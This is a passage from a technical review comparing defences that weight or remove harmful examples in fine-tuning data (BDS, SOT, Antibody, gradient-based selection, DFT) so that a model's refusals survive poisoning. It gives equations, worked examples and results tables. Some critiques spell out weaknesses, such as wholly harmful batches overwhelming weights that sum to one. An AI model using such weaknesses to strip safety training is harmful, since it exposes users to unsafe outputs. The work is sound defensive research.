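With 500 examples, TOSS was less safe than standard SFT by this measure. Two rounds of refinement removed almost all of the difference, which is the strongest argument for TOSS-Pro. But the refinement could draw on 22,000 harmful examples in the fine-tuning set. Both these and the initial reference examples came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so even a weak reference model had been trained on text similar to what it needed to find. A developer who doesn't know what kind of harm the data contain would have a harder task.

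TOSS needs more computation than standard SFT because the developer has to train two reference models and run both over the whole dataset. With 1,300 examples, batches of 64 and two passes, the harmful model needs only about 40 updates, compared with about 3,500 for fine-tuning on RedOrca. The task model can need far more, since the public release of OpenOrca has roughly four million examples and a 3% sample could be larger than RedOrca itself. TOSS-Pro adds another round of training and scoring each time it refines the harmful model. The team uses LoRA throughout, which keeps memory requirements modest, but reports no running times.

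Shen and colleagues report that learning the SEAL ranking took 14 hours with a 2.8-billion-parameter model or 20 hours with a 3.8-billion-parameter one, while standard SFT on Merlinite-7B took 16. Developers can reuse the results of either method. A SEAL ranking works for any model because it applies to whole examples, but a TOSS mask works only for models that divide text into the same tokens. When Li and colleagues applied the Llama-3-8B mask to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the HEx-PHI win rate was 66.89, which was higher than SEAL's 51.39 but well below the 87.54 on Llama-3-8B itself.

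## Example weights inferred from safe and harmful reference data

SEAL learns a weight for every example but uses the weights only to decide which examples to delete. The Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), from *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), instead uses its weights in the training loss. It infers the safety of each example together with the model's parameters. Models fine-tuned with BDS gave harmful answers to only 1% to 2% of test requests, even when most of the training data were harmful. Much of this protection probably comes from the trusted refusals that BDS adds to the training, and the rest from the weights.

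### Inferring the weights and the model together

BDS needs the user's fine-tuning set and a safe set that pairs harmful requests with safe answers. Each fine-tuning example $z_i$ has an unknown variable $w_i$, and a fixed function turns $w_i$ into a loss weight $s_i$. The aim is to find the posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each combination of parameters and weights in light of both datasets. By Bayes' theorem,

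$$p(\theta, w \mid D_{\text{ft}}, D_{\text{safe}}) \propto p(D_{\text{safe}} \mid \theta)\cdot \frac{p(D_{\text{ft}} \mid \theta, w)}{p(D_{\text{ft}} \mid w)}\cdot p(\theta, w)$$

The last factor is the prior, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. The other factors are likelihoods, which Hu and colleagues build from ordinary losses:

$$p(D_{\text{safe}} \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\sum_j \ell(z_j^{\text{safe}};\,\theta)}, \qquad p(D_{\text{ft}} \mid \theta, w) \propto e^{-\sum_i s_i\, \ell(z_i;\,\theta)}$$

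A model is therefore plausible if it has a low loss on the safe set and a low weighted loss on the user's data. The denominator $p(D_{\text{ft}} \mid w)$ adjusts for how well a model could fit the user's data if safety didn't matter. Hu and colleagues approximate the denominator with the loss of a second model, $\hat\theta$, fitted only to the weighted user data. They assume this loss is close to zero and drop it, so BDS never trains the second model.

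To draw from the posterior, BDS uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Leaving out the noise and the prior, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_j \ell(z_j^{\text{safe}};\theta) + \sum_i s_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\Big], \qquad w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla_w \sum_i s_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

with small batches in place of the full sums. The provider deploys the parameters from the last step. That is a single draw from the posterior, so in practice BDS works much like ordinary training that adjusts the weights and the model in turn.

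The prior on the model's parameters is Gaussian, which has the same effect as the weight decay common in fine-tuning. The prior on $w$ is flat, so BDS has no built-in assumption about how much of the data is harmful. With 10% harmful data, the flat prior gave 1.20% harmful answers, while five Gaussian priors on $w$ gave between 20.10% and 21.80%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian prior imposes wrong constraints on the weights.

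They also report that BDS is robust to the starting value of $w$, but this test couldn't have failed. The function they use for $s_i$ depends only on differences between the variables, so any starting value shared by all of them has the same effect. The harmful scores in this test still ranged from 1.10 to 1.50, which indicates how much results vary by chance.

### Why a high loss lowers the weight

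That function is the softmax, $s_i = e^{w_i} / \sum_k e^{w_k}$, which makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to 1. The weight update then moves $w_i$ in proportion to

$$-s_i\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell), \qquad \bar\ell = \sum_k s_k\,\ell_k$$

An example's weight rises if its loss is below the weighted average $\bar\ell$ and falls if its loss is above it. Suppose a dataset has two easy benign examples, one hard benign example and one harmful example, and their losses stay fixed. The table uses a step size of 1 and scales the weights so that an equal share is 1.

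| Example | Loss | Start | After 1 update | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benign (each of two) | 0.4 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| Hard benign | 1.6 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Harmful | 3.2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The hard example's loss starts only slightly above the average of 1.4. As the easy examples gain weight, the average falls to 0.79, well below the hard example's loss.

In real training, the model soon learns most benign examples, so their losses fall and their weights recover. It would learn the harmful ones too, but training on the safe set reinforces refusals of similar requests, so the harmful examples' losses stay high. When Hu and colleagues removed the safe set, 77.90% of answers were harmful.

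They also tried a sigmoid and the identity function, which uses $w_i$ itself as the weight. Under both, every weight can only fall, because the loss is always positive. With the sigmoid, 16.70% of answers were harmful and task accuracy was 92.23%. With the identity, 16.50% were harmful and accuracy was 0%. An identity weight can become negative, and the model would then learn to avoid the training answer.

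### A network that predicts the weights

BDS has one free variable per example, so it has to infer weights again whenever new data arrive. Hu and colleagues therefore also train a network with 125 million parameters to read an example and predict its $w_i$. They update this network with the same gradient, passed back through its output.

On SST2, the film-review task, 1.70% of answers were harmful with the network and 1.20% with the free variables, with identical accuracy. The network also produced weights that worked on data it wasn't trained on, with 2.50% harmful answers on new SST2 examples and 2.80% on the AGNEWS news-sorting task.

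The network may also weight hard examples differently. A free variable depends only on its own example's loss relative to the average, whereas a network tends to give similar weights to similar texts. A difficult film review could then get a higher weight because it resembles thousands of easy ones, while a harmless question about poisons could get a lower weight because it resembles harmful questions. Hu and colleagues don't compare the two versions on such cases.

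### Results by harmful fraction and task

The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model labels unsafe, measured on 1,000 held-out requests from BeaverTails. The main experiments fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 1,000 SST2 examples, and the safe set contains another 1,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, Booster, the strongest competing defence, trains the model to resist simulated harmful updates.

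| Harmful fraction | Harm: SFT | Harm: Booster | Harm: BDS | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: BDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 81.54 | 93.81 |
| 5% | 21.90 | 4.80 | 1.60 | 91.74 | 94.04 |
| 10% | 33.70 | 8.30 | 1.20 | 93.12 | 93.69 |
| 20% | 61.70 | 25.50 | 1.30 | 92.89 | 93.69 |
| 50% | – | 77.20 | 1.20 | – | 93.00 |
| 90% | – | 75.90 | 1.50 | – | 92.89 |
| 100% | – | 76.60 | 1.80 | – | – |

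The results are similar on other tasks with 10% harmful data. AlpacaEval tests general instruction-following, and a language model judges the answers.

| Task | Harm: SFT | Harm: BDS | Task score: SFT | Task score: BDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.70 | 1.20 | 93.12 | 93.69 |
| AGNEWS | 30.70 | 1.10 | 85.90 | 89.10 |
| GSM8K | 14.80 | 2.00 | 15.20 | 18.30 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.70 | 2.30 | 45.67 | 48.08 |

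In these runs, the harmful training examples, the safe set and the test requests all come from BeaverTails, which makes the problem easier. BDS also kept harmful scores low, between 0.80 and 1.90, when the harmful training data came from two other collections, RealToxicityPrompts and AdvBench.

The weights alone can't explain the last row of the first table, because weights that sum to 1 can't reduce the total influence of a wholly harmful dataset. The protection has to come mainly from the safe set, which Hu and colleagues enlarged to 5,000 examples for this run.

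### How much the weights add to the safe data

Standard SFT in these tables trains the base model on the safe set first and then on the user's data alone, while BDS trains on both throughout. The comparison therefore combines the effect of the example weights with the effect of training on refusals during fine-tuning.

One ablation isolates the effect of the weights. On SST2 with 30% harmful data, training on the mixed datasets without weights gave a harmful score of 11.20 and an accuracy of 93.69%. Adding the weights gave 1.20 and 93.32%. The weights prevented about 100 harmful answers in 1,000, far more than chance would explain, but the model misclassified about three more of the 872 test reviews.

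Mixing in the safe data seems to lower the harmful score more than the weights do, though. Standard SFT already scored 61.70 with 20% harmful data, and its score would probably have been no lower with 30%. By that estimate, the safe data lower the score by about 50 points and the weights lower it by another 10.

This also affects the comparison with filtering out harmful examples. Hu and colleagues tested two filters, a language model that judges whether each example is harmful and SAFT, which uses the model's internal activations to flag examples. With 30% harmful data, filtering with the judge gave a harmful score of 40.5 and filtering with SAFT gave 29.6. Both are much worse than the 11.20 from the unweighted mixture, which removed nothing. The most likely explanation is that the filtered runs had no safe data during fine-tuning. The filters also seem weak. With 10% harmful data, filtering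 with the judge gave 35.2, slightly worse than the 33.70 without a filter.

A fair test would use BDS's own weights to choose which examples to remove, and would keep the safe set in training. Hu and colleagues don't report such a run, or one that rounds the weights to 0 or 1. In their plots, for harmful fractions from 20% to 90%, the learned weights separate into a high group and a low group, with almost all harmful examples in the low one. This suggests that rounding would change little, in which case BDS may be close to a removal method that finds its own cut-off. That would still be valuable, because with SEAL the developer must choose how much to discard without knowing the harmful fraction.

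### Hard but benign examples

Most benign examples end up in the high group, but some don't. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that without trusted examples of the user's task, the inferred weights may reduce the influence of useful data as well as harmful data. Their detailed analysis covers only the identity function, but the softmax has a similar problem because some examples must always have an above-average loss.

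Without the dropped term, BDS treats a high loss the same way whether the answer conflicts with the refusals or the text is difficult. With the term, each weight would depend on $\ell(z_i;\theta) - \ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$, the gap between the loss of the safety-trained model and that of a model fitted only to the user's data. If the second model had a loss of 1.4 on the hard benign example above and 0.5 on the harmful one, the gaps would be 0.2 and 2.7, so the hard example would look almost as safe as an easy one. TOSS subtracts the losses of two reference models for a similar reason.

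Dropping the term is reasonable in these experiments, where the model sees 1,000 examples 20 times and can learn most of them almost perfectly. It's less reasonable with a large dataset and one or two passes, because the loss on many benign examples would still be high when training ends.

The task results don't show a large drop in performance. Accuracy on GSM8K, the hardest task here, was 3.1 points higher with BDS than with standard SFT. But average accuracy can be high even if the model never learned a group of examples, and Hu and colleagues don't break down the weights by difficulty. SST2 answers are only a word long, so that dataset has few hard examples.

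Benign examples that resemble harmful ones are probably at greater risk. The safe set trains the model to refuse dangerous-sounding requests, which raises the loss on examples that answer such requests helpfully. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the BDS model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts. For instance, it declined to discuss how to poison someone in the video game *The Witcher 3*. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model's limited understanding of language, but they don't give its refusal rate without BDS. As with STAR-DSS, a security or medical dataset would be a better test.

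### Adding distance from harmful data

BDS and SEAL both learn their weights from trusted data alone. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) argues that favoring data close to safe examples is not enough, because harmful text can resemble safe text in format and topic. Its method, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), also favors data far from known harmful examples. The criticism is a little unfair to BDS, whose safe set contains harmful requests and teaches the model to oppose harmful answers to them, although BDS has no examples of those answers.

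SOT is named after optimal transport, which measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Imagine a pile of sand at each training example, with a height equal to its weight, and a hole of equal size at each reference example. The transport distance, OT, is the least total effort needed to fill the holes, counting the amount of sand times how far it travels. SOT measures how far apart two examples are by comparing the aligned model's internal representations of them. It then looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

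$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}\big(P(w), Q\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}\big(P(w), M\big)$$

$P(w)$ is the weighted training set, $Q$ is a set of 50 trusted examples from the user's task, and $M$ is a set of 5,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. The team sets $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the pull towards $Q$ and the push away from $M$ count equally.

With only one reference example on each side, the contribution per unit of weight is half the distance to the safe example minus half the distance to the harmful one. These distances are invented:

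| Training example | Distance to safe | Distance to harmful | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task example | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.30 |
| Unusual benign example | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.10 |
| Disguised harmful example | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.15 |
| Refusal of a harmful request | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.15 |

The pull toward safe reference data would, by itself, rank the disguised harmful example above the unusual benign one, and the push away from harmful reference data reverses that order. But the refusal scores as badly as the harmful example because it is about the same subject. When there are many reference examples, the weights must also be spread out enough to match all of them.

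SOT starts with equal weights on all examples. In each of 250 rounds, it finds the optimal transport plans and then adjusts the weights to lower the objective. It then deletes the 20% of examples with the lowest weights and fine-tunes on the rest with a weighted loss.

The paper's examples include some benign text that the push alone penalised but the full method kept, such as a description of the television programme *Dateline NBC* that mentions crime. In another example, SOT gave a low weight to a harmless request to correct the capitalisation in a sentence about noise in a yard. The team counts this as a success because the instruction is vague. A low weight therefore partly reflects quality or similarity to the task, as it does in SEAL.

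### Results against the Bayesian method and removal

The main tests use 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests that DeepSeek-V3 judges harmful. MetaMathQA contains maths questions, and LegalBench-QA contains legal questions.

| Task | SFT | SEAL | DSIR | BDS | SOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimOrca | 42.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
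| AGNEWS | 29.1 | 28.8 | 9.0 | 25.1 | 5.4 |
| MetaMathQA | 37.1 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | 40.3 | 39.2 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| LegalBench-QA | 25.9 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 10.5 |

SOT was the safest method on every task, though the removal method DSIR came close on GSM8K without using any harmful reference data. DSIR reduced task accuracy more on AGNEWS, where it scored 75.7%, compared with 85.9% for SOT and 87.6% for standard SFT.

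The BDS figures differ greatly from those of Hu and colleagues, and on SlimOrca BDS was less safe than no defence. The safe data may be one reason. BDS depends on examples of refusals, while SOT's trusted examples are ordinary task data, and it is unclear from the description of the BDS runs which kind they used. If BDS had only task data, its failure would be consistent with the 77.90% in Hu and colleagues' run without a safe set. The models, the judge and the harmful data also differ, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

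SOT has the opposite requirement. Replacing its 50 task examples with general safe data from BeaverTails raised harmful answers on SlimOrca from 19.7% to 54.3%. The BeaverTails examples are probably close in subject to harmful requests, so the pull towards them would favour the wrong training examples. Swapping the harmful reference set for another made almost no difference.

### Removal and weighting with the same scores

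The team's ablation on SlimOrca compares removing examples with partially weighting them, using the same learned weights for both. The judge also rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Treatment | Harmful answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 42.6% | 3.764 |
| Random removal of 20% | 36.0% | 3.753 |
| Weighting only | 37.7% | 3.745 |
| Removal only | 20.5% | 3.834 |
| Removal, then weighting | 19.7% | 3.895 |
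| Removal and weighting, pull only | 22.4% | 3.780 |
| Removal and weighting, push only | 44.1% | 3.779 |

Removal provided nearly all the protection. Weighting alone was no safer than deleting a random fifth of the data, and adding it after removal prevented only eight more harmful answers in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The safety figures don't support the strong synergy that *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* describes between the two steps. The small rise in helpfulness is better evidence for weighting, though it comes from one comparison judged by a language model.

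The push also helped less than the criticism of earlier methods suggests. The pull alone reduced harmful answers by 20.2 points, and adding the push reduced them by another 2.7.

Removing examples did not visibly hurt task performance either. SOT deleted 1,000 examples from a dataset that contained 500 harmful ones, so at least half of the deleted examples were benign, yet helpfulness rose slightly. SlimOrca is a broad collection in which many examples can replace each other, so deleting as many examples from a specialised dataset could hurt performance more.

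Removing harmful examples may not fully explain the gain in safety. In the team's plot, SAFT catches about as many harmful examples as the pull-only version, and both find most of them within the lowest-ranked 20% of the data. Yet the model trained on the data SAFT kept gave harmful answers 39.5% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the pull-only version. The choice of which benign examples to keep may also matter, or results may vary widely between training runs.

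The ablation tests only mild downweighting. Equal weighting would give each example a weight of about 1, and harmful examples averaged 0.77 while safe ones averaged 1.01. Harmful data therefore kept about 7.8% of the total weight, down from 10%. The weights rank examples well but barely downweight the harmful ones, whereas BDS separates the examples into two groups. Running SOT with a sharper weighting function, so that low-ranked examples kept perhaps a tenth of their normal weight, would be a much better test of whether downweighting can match removal.

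## Example weights from the model's own tendency to refuse

BDS and SOT use reference data to determine which fine-tuning examples should get less weight. A safety-trained model can provide some of this information itself, because it tends to refuse harmful requests and answer others. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) turns this tendency into example weights. Fine-tuning then needs no labels on the user's data and no guardrail model, but the provider must first give the model a special kind of safety training. In most experiments, the resulting models gave harmful answers to about 1% of test requests, but the weights account for only part of this low rate.

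### Comparing each response with a refusal

For each example in a batch of $B$, the current model computes the probability of the given response $y_i$ and of a generic refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Antibody picks the refusal at random from a list of 100. The score $r_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio, and a softmax over the batch turns the scores into weights:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

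The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights react to differences in score. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1. Here is an invented batch of four, in which ordinary SFT would give every example a weight of 0.25:

| Example | Log-probability of response | Log-probability of refusal | Score | Weight at $\tau=1$ | Weight at $\tau=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benign | −5 | −8 | 3 | 0.662 | 0.374 |
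| Typical benign | −7 | −9 | 2 | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| Hard benign | −9 | −10 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.227 |
| Harmful | −8 | −6 | −2 | 0.004 | 0.107 |

The harmful response is more probable than the hard benign one, so a method that uses only the loss, as BDS does, would downweight the benign example instead of the harmful one. Comparing each response with a refusal gives the harmful example the lower weight.

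Choosing the temperature involves a trade-off between suppressing harmful examples and weighting benign ones equally. At $\tau=1$ the harmful example has almost no influence, but the easy benign example counts seven times as much as the hard one. At $\tau=4$ the benign weights are closer together, but the harmful example keeps 43% of its ordinary weight. Nguyen and colleagues describe the ideal outcome as zero weight for harmful examples and equal weights for benign ones, which is hard removal. In this batch, deleting every example with a score below zero would achieve that. They argue that a fixed cut-off like SEAL's is fragile when the harmful fraction is unknown, but their experiments include neither SEAL nor a cut-off on their own score.

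Response length can also distort the weights, because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token. Two maths solutions with an average loss of 0.3 per token, one 50 tokens long and the other 100, have log-probabilities of −15 and −30. If the refusals are equally likely, the shorter solution gets about three million times the weight at $\tau=1$. The published formula doesn't correct for this, and the derivation assumes that responses have similar lengths. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would mostly solve the problem.

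### A batch with only harmful examples

Antibody's weights sum to 1 within each batch, so, as in BDS, they can't reduce the total influence of wholly harmful data. Suppose all four examples in a batch are harmful, with scores of −2, −3, −4 and −5. The weights at $\tau=1$ are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the request that the model is least inclined to refuse gets most of the influence. Subtracting 10 from every score wouldn't change these weights.

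One benign example is often enough to prevent this. In a batch of 16, the size used in most of the experiments, a benign example with a score of 3 would get 91% of the total weight if the other 15 examples were harmful and had scores of −2. If 25% of the data were harmful, the highest fraction that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a batch of 16 would almost never be wholly harmful. If 90% were harmful, about 19% of batches would be wholly harmful, and if the entire upload were harmful, every batch would be.

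Replacing the softmax with an absolute weight, such as the sigmoid of each score, would help with occasional harmful batches. The four harmful examples above would keep about 5% of their ordinary weight on average. This change would help less with a wholly harmful upload, because the AdamW optimiser mostly cancels a reduction that applies to every batch. A provider would need something else in the loss, such as trusted data or a KL penalty, to preserve the refusals.

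### Drift and the earlier alignment stage

Antibody recalculates the weights at every update, using a model that the user's data are changing. If the model learns a little from harmful examples, harmful responses become more probable and refusals less so. The harmful examples then gain weight, and the model learns more from them. In the batch of four, if the harmful example's score rose from −2 to 2, its weight at $\tau=1$ would increase from 0.4% to 20%.

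STAR-DSS avoids this because it computes its guardrail scores before training, and the five-token constraint lowers a token's weight as the token becomes more probable.

Antibody's feedback also favours benign examples, because their scores rise as the model learns the task. The weights stay the same if all scores rise equally, so the outcome depends on whether the scores of benign or harmful examples rise faster. Scoring every example once with the aligned model would prevent drift in the weights, but Nguyen and colleagues want the weights to adapt and don't report that version.

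They try to keep harmful scores low through the alignment stage, the safety training that comes before the user's data. It uses 4,972 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and with a harmful answer. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}})$$

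The first term is the ordinary loss on refusals. The second measures how far the loss on harmful answers could fall if the parameters moved a short distance. Keeping the second term small puts the model in a flat region, where a step of harmful training lowers that loss only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients at the start of fine-tuning. They found that harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones, whereas in an ordinary safety-trained model they have larger ones.

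The third term is meant to counter the feedback. The provider simulates an attack by moving the parameters one step towards harmful answers, giving $\theta_{\text{pert}}$, then trains the model so that this perturbed copy still assigns a high probability to a generic refusal. If this works, the denominator of the score stays large after some drift, so the weights on harmful examples stay small.

In plots, the scores of harmful and benign examples appear to move further apart during fine-tuning. The team also tried PureBad, whose 100 harmful examples come from a different source than the alignment data. After fine-tuning, most harmful examples had negative scores, while benign ones kept positive scores. This is encouraging, but for this test the team reported only scores, not how often the model gave harmful answers. The protection also weakened at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ten times the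 default, where harmful answers began to rise significantly.

### Results by harmful fraction

After the alignment stage, the main experiments fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples from GSM8K and the harmful data. A moderation model judges the answers to 699 harmful requests. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs. Booster, which simulates harmful updates during safety training, is the competing defence most similar to Antibody, because its loss matches the first two terms of Antibody's loss when $\lambda_t$ is constant.

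| Harmful fraction | Harm: SFT | Harm: Booster | Harm: Antibody | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: Booster | Accuracy: Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05 | 1.38 | 0.95 | 12.23 | 16.53 | 15.83 |
| 5% | 10.68 | 1.76 | 1.14 | 11.83 | 15.97 | 14.57 |
| 10% | 15.59 | 2.91 | 0.95 | 11.43 | 16.50 | 15.40 |
| 15% | 19.06 | 5.10 | 1.14 | 10.90 | 16.30 | 15.40 |
| 20% | 23.94 | 9.06 | 1.24 | 10.90 | 16.43 | 15.07 |
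| 25% | 27.85 | 13.49 | 1.29 | 10.53 | 15.70 | 14.37 |

Antibody's rate of harmful answers barely changes as the share of harmful fine-tuning data grows, while Booster's rises quickly once that share exceeds 10%. Antibody is about one point less accurate than Booster but more accurate than standard SFT. The same pattern holds on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B when 20% of the data is harmful, with Antibody's rates of harmful answers on GSM8K at 0.62% and 0.91%, respectively.

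The method did much worse on AlpacaEval, the general instruction-following task. With Antibody, 24.18% of answers were harmful, against 39.48% for standard SFT and 11.44% for Lisa, a defence that alternates between the user's data and refusal examples. This run lasted 100 passes instead of 20, so the model had more time to drift. General instructions also resemble harmful requests more than arithmetic does, so the two groups of scores may have overlapped. This is only one run, but of the four tasks, AlpacaEval is the closest to how many customers use fine-tuning.

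### How much the weighting adds

The team's ablation adds one component at a time, using GSM8K with 20% harmful data:

| Treatment | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT in both stages | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Flatness term in the alignment stage | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| Flatness term and weighting | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| Flatness term, weighting and refusal term | 1.24 | 15.07 |

Flatness accounts for the largest drop in harmful answers and all of the gain in accuracy. Weighting then prevents a further 8.6 harmful answers per 100 but lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. Another run of the version without the refusal term gave 5.06% and 14.27%, so the published figures can vary by about half a point between runs.

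The components might contribute different amounts if they were added in another order. No run uses the weights on a model with ordinary safety training, the case most developers face, and no run combines the complete alignment stage with ordinary fine-tuning. A close substitute for the second missing run is Booster with the refusal term added, which gave 5.34% harmful answers and an accuracy of 15.33%. Compared with that model, full Antibody prevents only about four more harmful answers per 100, with almost no loss of accuracy.

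Other fine-tuning defences can prevent harmful answers about as well as the weights do. Booster followed by Lisa allowed 1.29% harmful answers on the same task, practically the same as Antibody, though its accuracy was lower, at 12.23%. Averaged over three tasks on Gemma-2-9B, this combination allowed 2.72% harmful answers, compared with 4.71% for Antibody. The weights' main advantage over mixing in refusals may therefore be better task performance on some models.

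The score also misses training examples that cause harm without looking like harmful requests. An aligned model is unlikely to refuse the harmless tasks in the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" conversations, so Antibody would probably give them ordinary or high weights. The same applies to benign data that weaken refusals by accident.

### Discarding examples with large gradients

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this accidental damage with a method that needs no safety labels, refusals or harmful data. The method removes examples whose gradients are unusually large or small, on the theory that large gradients occur where the training answer conflicts with what the model learned in safety training.

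In each batch, the method drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68%. It then computes the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, for each remaining example and trains on those closest to the median norm, up to 20% of the original batch. For example, if seven examples remained from a batch of ten, with norms of 1.2, 2.5, 3.4, 3.9, 4.6, 9 and 17, it would train on the two with norms of 3.9 and 3.4.

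A preliminary experiment compared subsets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 benign instructions. These are the ASRs on AdvBench:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.1 | 18.4 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Since the subsets are the same size, the difference can't come from training on less data. The difference seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that the choice of benign examples hardly mattered, but their sets were much smaller, and a different ranking might have given different results.

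The large-gradient examples are mostly short answers, such as classifications. They average 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group and 201.7 for the small-gradient group. Bach and colleagues explain that the aligned model tends to give wordy answers, so it assigns terse ones a low probability. This fits the earlier finding that opening tokens have the largest gradients. In an average over tokens, the first five tokens carry 43% of the weight in an 11.5-token answer but only 2.5% in a 201.7-token one. Selecting by gradient may therefore be partly a way to reduce the influence of opening tokens, which could be tested by comparing answers of equal length.

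In the main experiments, the team trained each model on Dolly, then mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench and the average task score over the stages of training. The KL column shows results for standard SFT with a KL penalty.

| Model | ASR: SFT | ASR: random | ASR: KL | ASR: selection | Task: SFT | Task: random | Task: KL | Task: selection |
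|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 43.6 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 58.1 |

Selection made all three models much safer without noticeably lowering their task scores. Choosing the smallest gradients instead made them safer still, with ASRs of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Safety also depended heavily on the order of the tasks. With selection, Llama's ASR was 18.3% in the order above, but only 1.0% and 0.8% in two other orders.

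However, most of the protection may come from dropping examples with extreme losses rather than from the gradient ranking. On Qwen3-4B, the team also tried keeping 60% of each batch. The loss filter leaves only about 68%, so the ranking then discards very little, but the ASR was still 6.6%, compared with 6.0% when keeping 20%. A run with the loss filter alone would settle this, and it would avoid the gradient calculations, which make training 50% slower.

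Bach and colleagues don't test graded example weights. The closest method they compare with selection is gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best clipping setting gave an attack success rate of 31.2%, against 10.2% for selection. They conclude that the problem lies in which examples the model learns from, not in the size of the gradients. But standard clipping shrinks the gradient of the whole batch, so an example with four times the gradient of another still has four times its influence. In their Dolly data, the average gradient norm was 16.77 in the large-gradient group and 3.89 in the moderate one. Giving the large-gradient group a weight of 0.23 would equalise the two groups' influence and directly test downweighting against removal.

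### Could general token weighting protect refusals?

Several recent methods apply a similar idea to tokens, with the aim of improving task performance. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. If $p_t$ is this probability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t$$

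where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the optimiser treats the weight as a constant. The motivation comes from reinforcement learning. Seen that way, standard SFT gives a training response an implicit reward of one over its probability, so unlikely responses can produce very large and unstable updates. The DFT weight cancels this factor. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT's objective is a tighter lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective than that of standard SFT, unless the model finds all the demonstrations equally likely.

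DFT can produce much larger gains than standard SFT. In *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 20,000 maths problems and averaged its scores over five tests. The average was 14.63% before this training, 15.47% after standard SFT and 29.30% after DFT.

An affirmative opening to a harmful request is also an unlikely token in an aligned model, so DFT might protect refusals by accident. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.001, DFT gives it a weight of 0.001 at the first update, whereas the five-token constraint starts it at 1. Suppose training raises the probability $p$ of "Sure" at one position, while everything else stays fixed and refusal is the only alternative. The log-odds of "Sure" then rise at a rate proportional to $1-p$ under standard SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 therefore takes about 128 times as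 many small steps under DFT as under standard SFT. If the token is already likely, the difference is much smaller, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 1.3 times as many.

This is conjecture. Measurements of refusals in aligned models fine-tuned with DFT are hard to find, if they exist. Jia and colleagues deliberately used base models without instruction tuning, so their experiments couldn't show whether DFT preserves refusals. Two findings offer some indirect support. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports that DFT lowers the probability of some training tokens instead of raising it for all of them, and Bach and colleagues protected refusals by removing answers to which the model assigned low probability.

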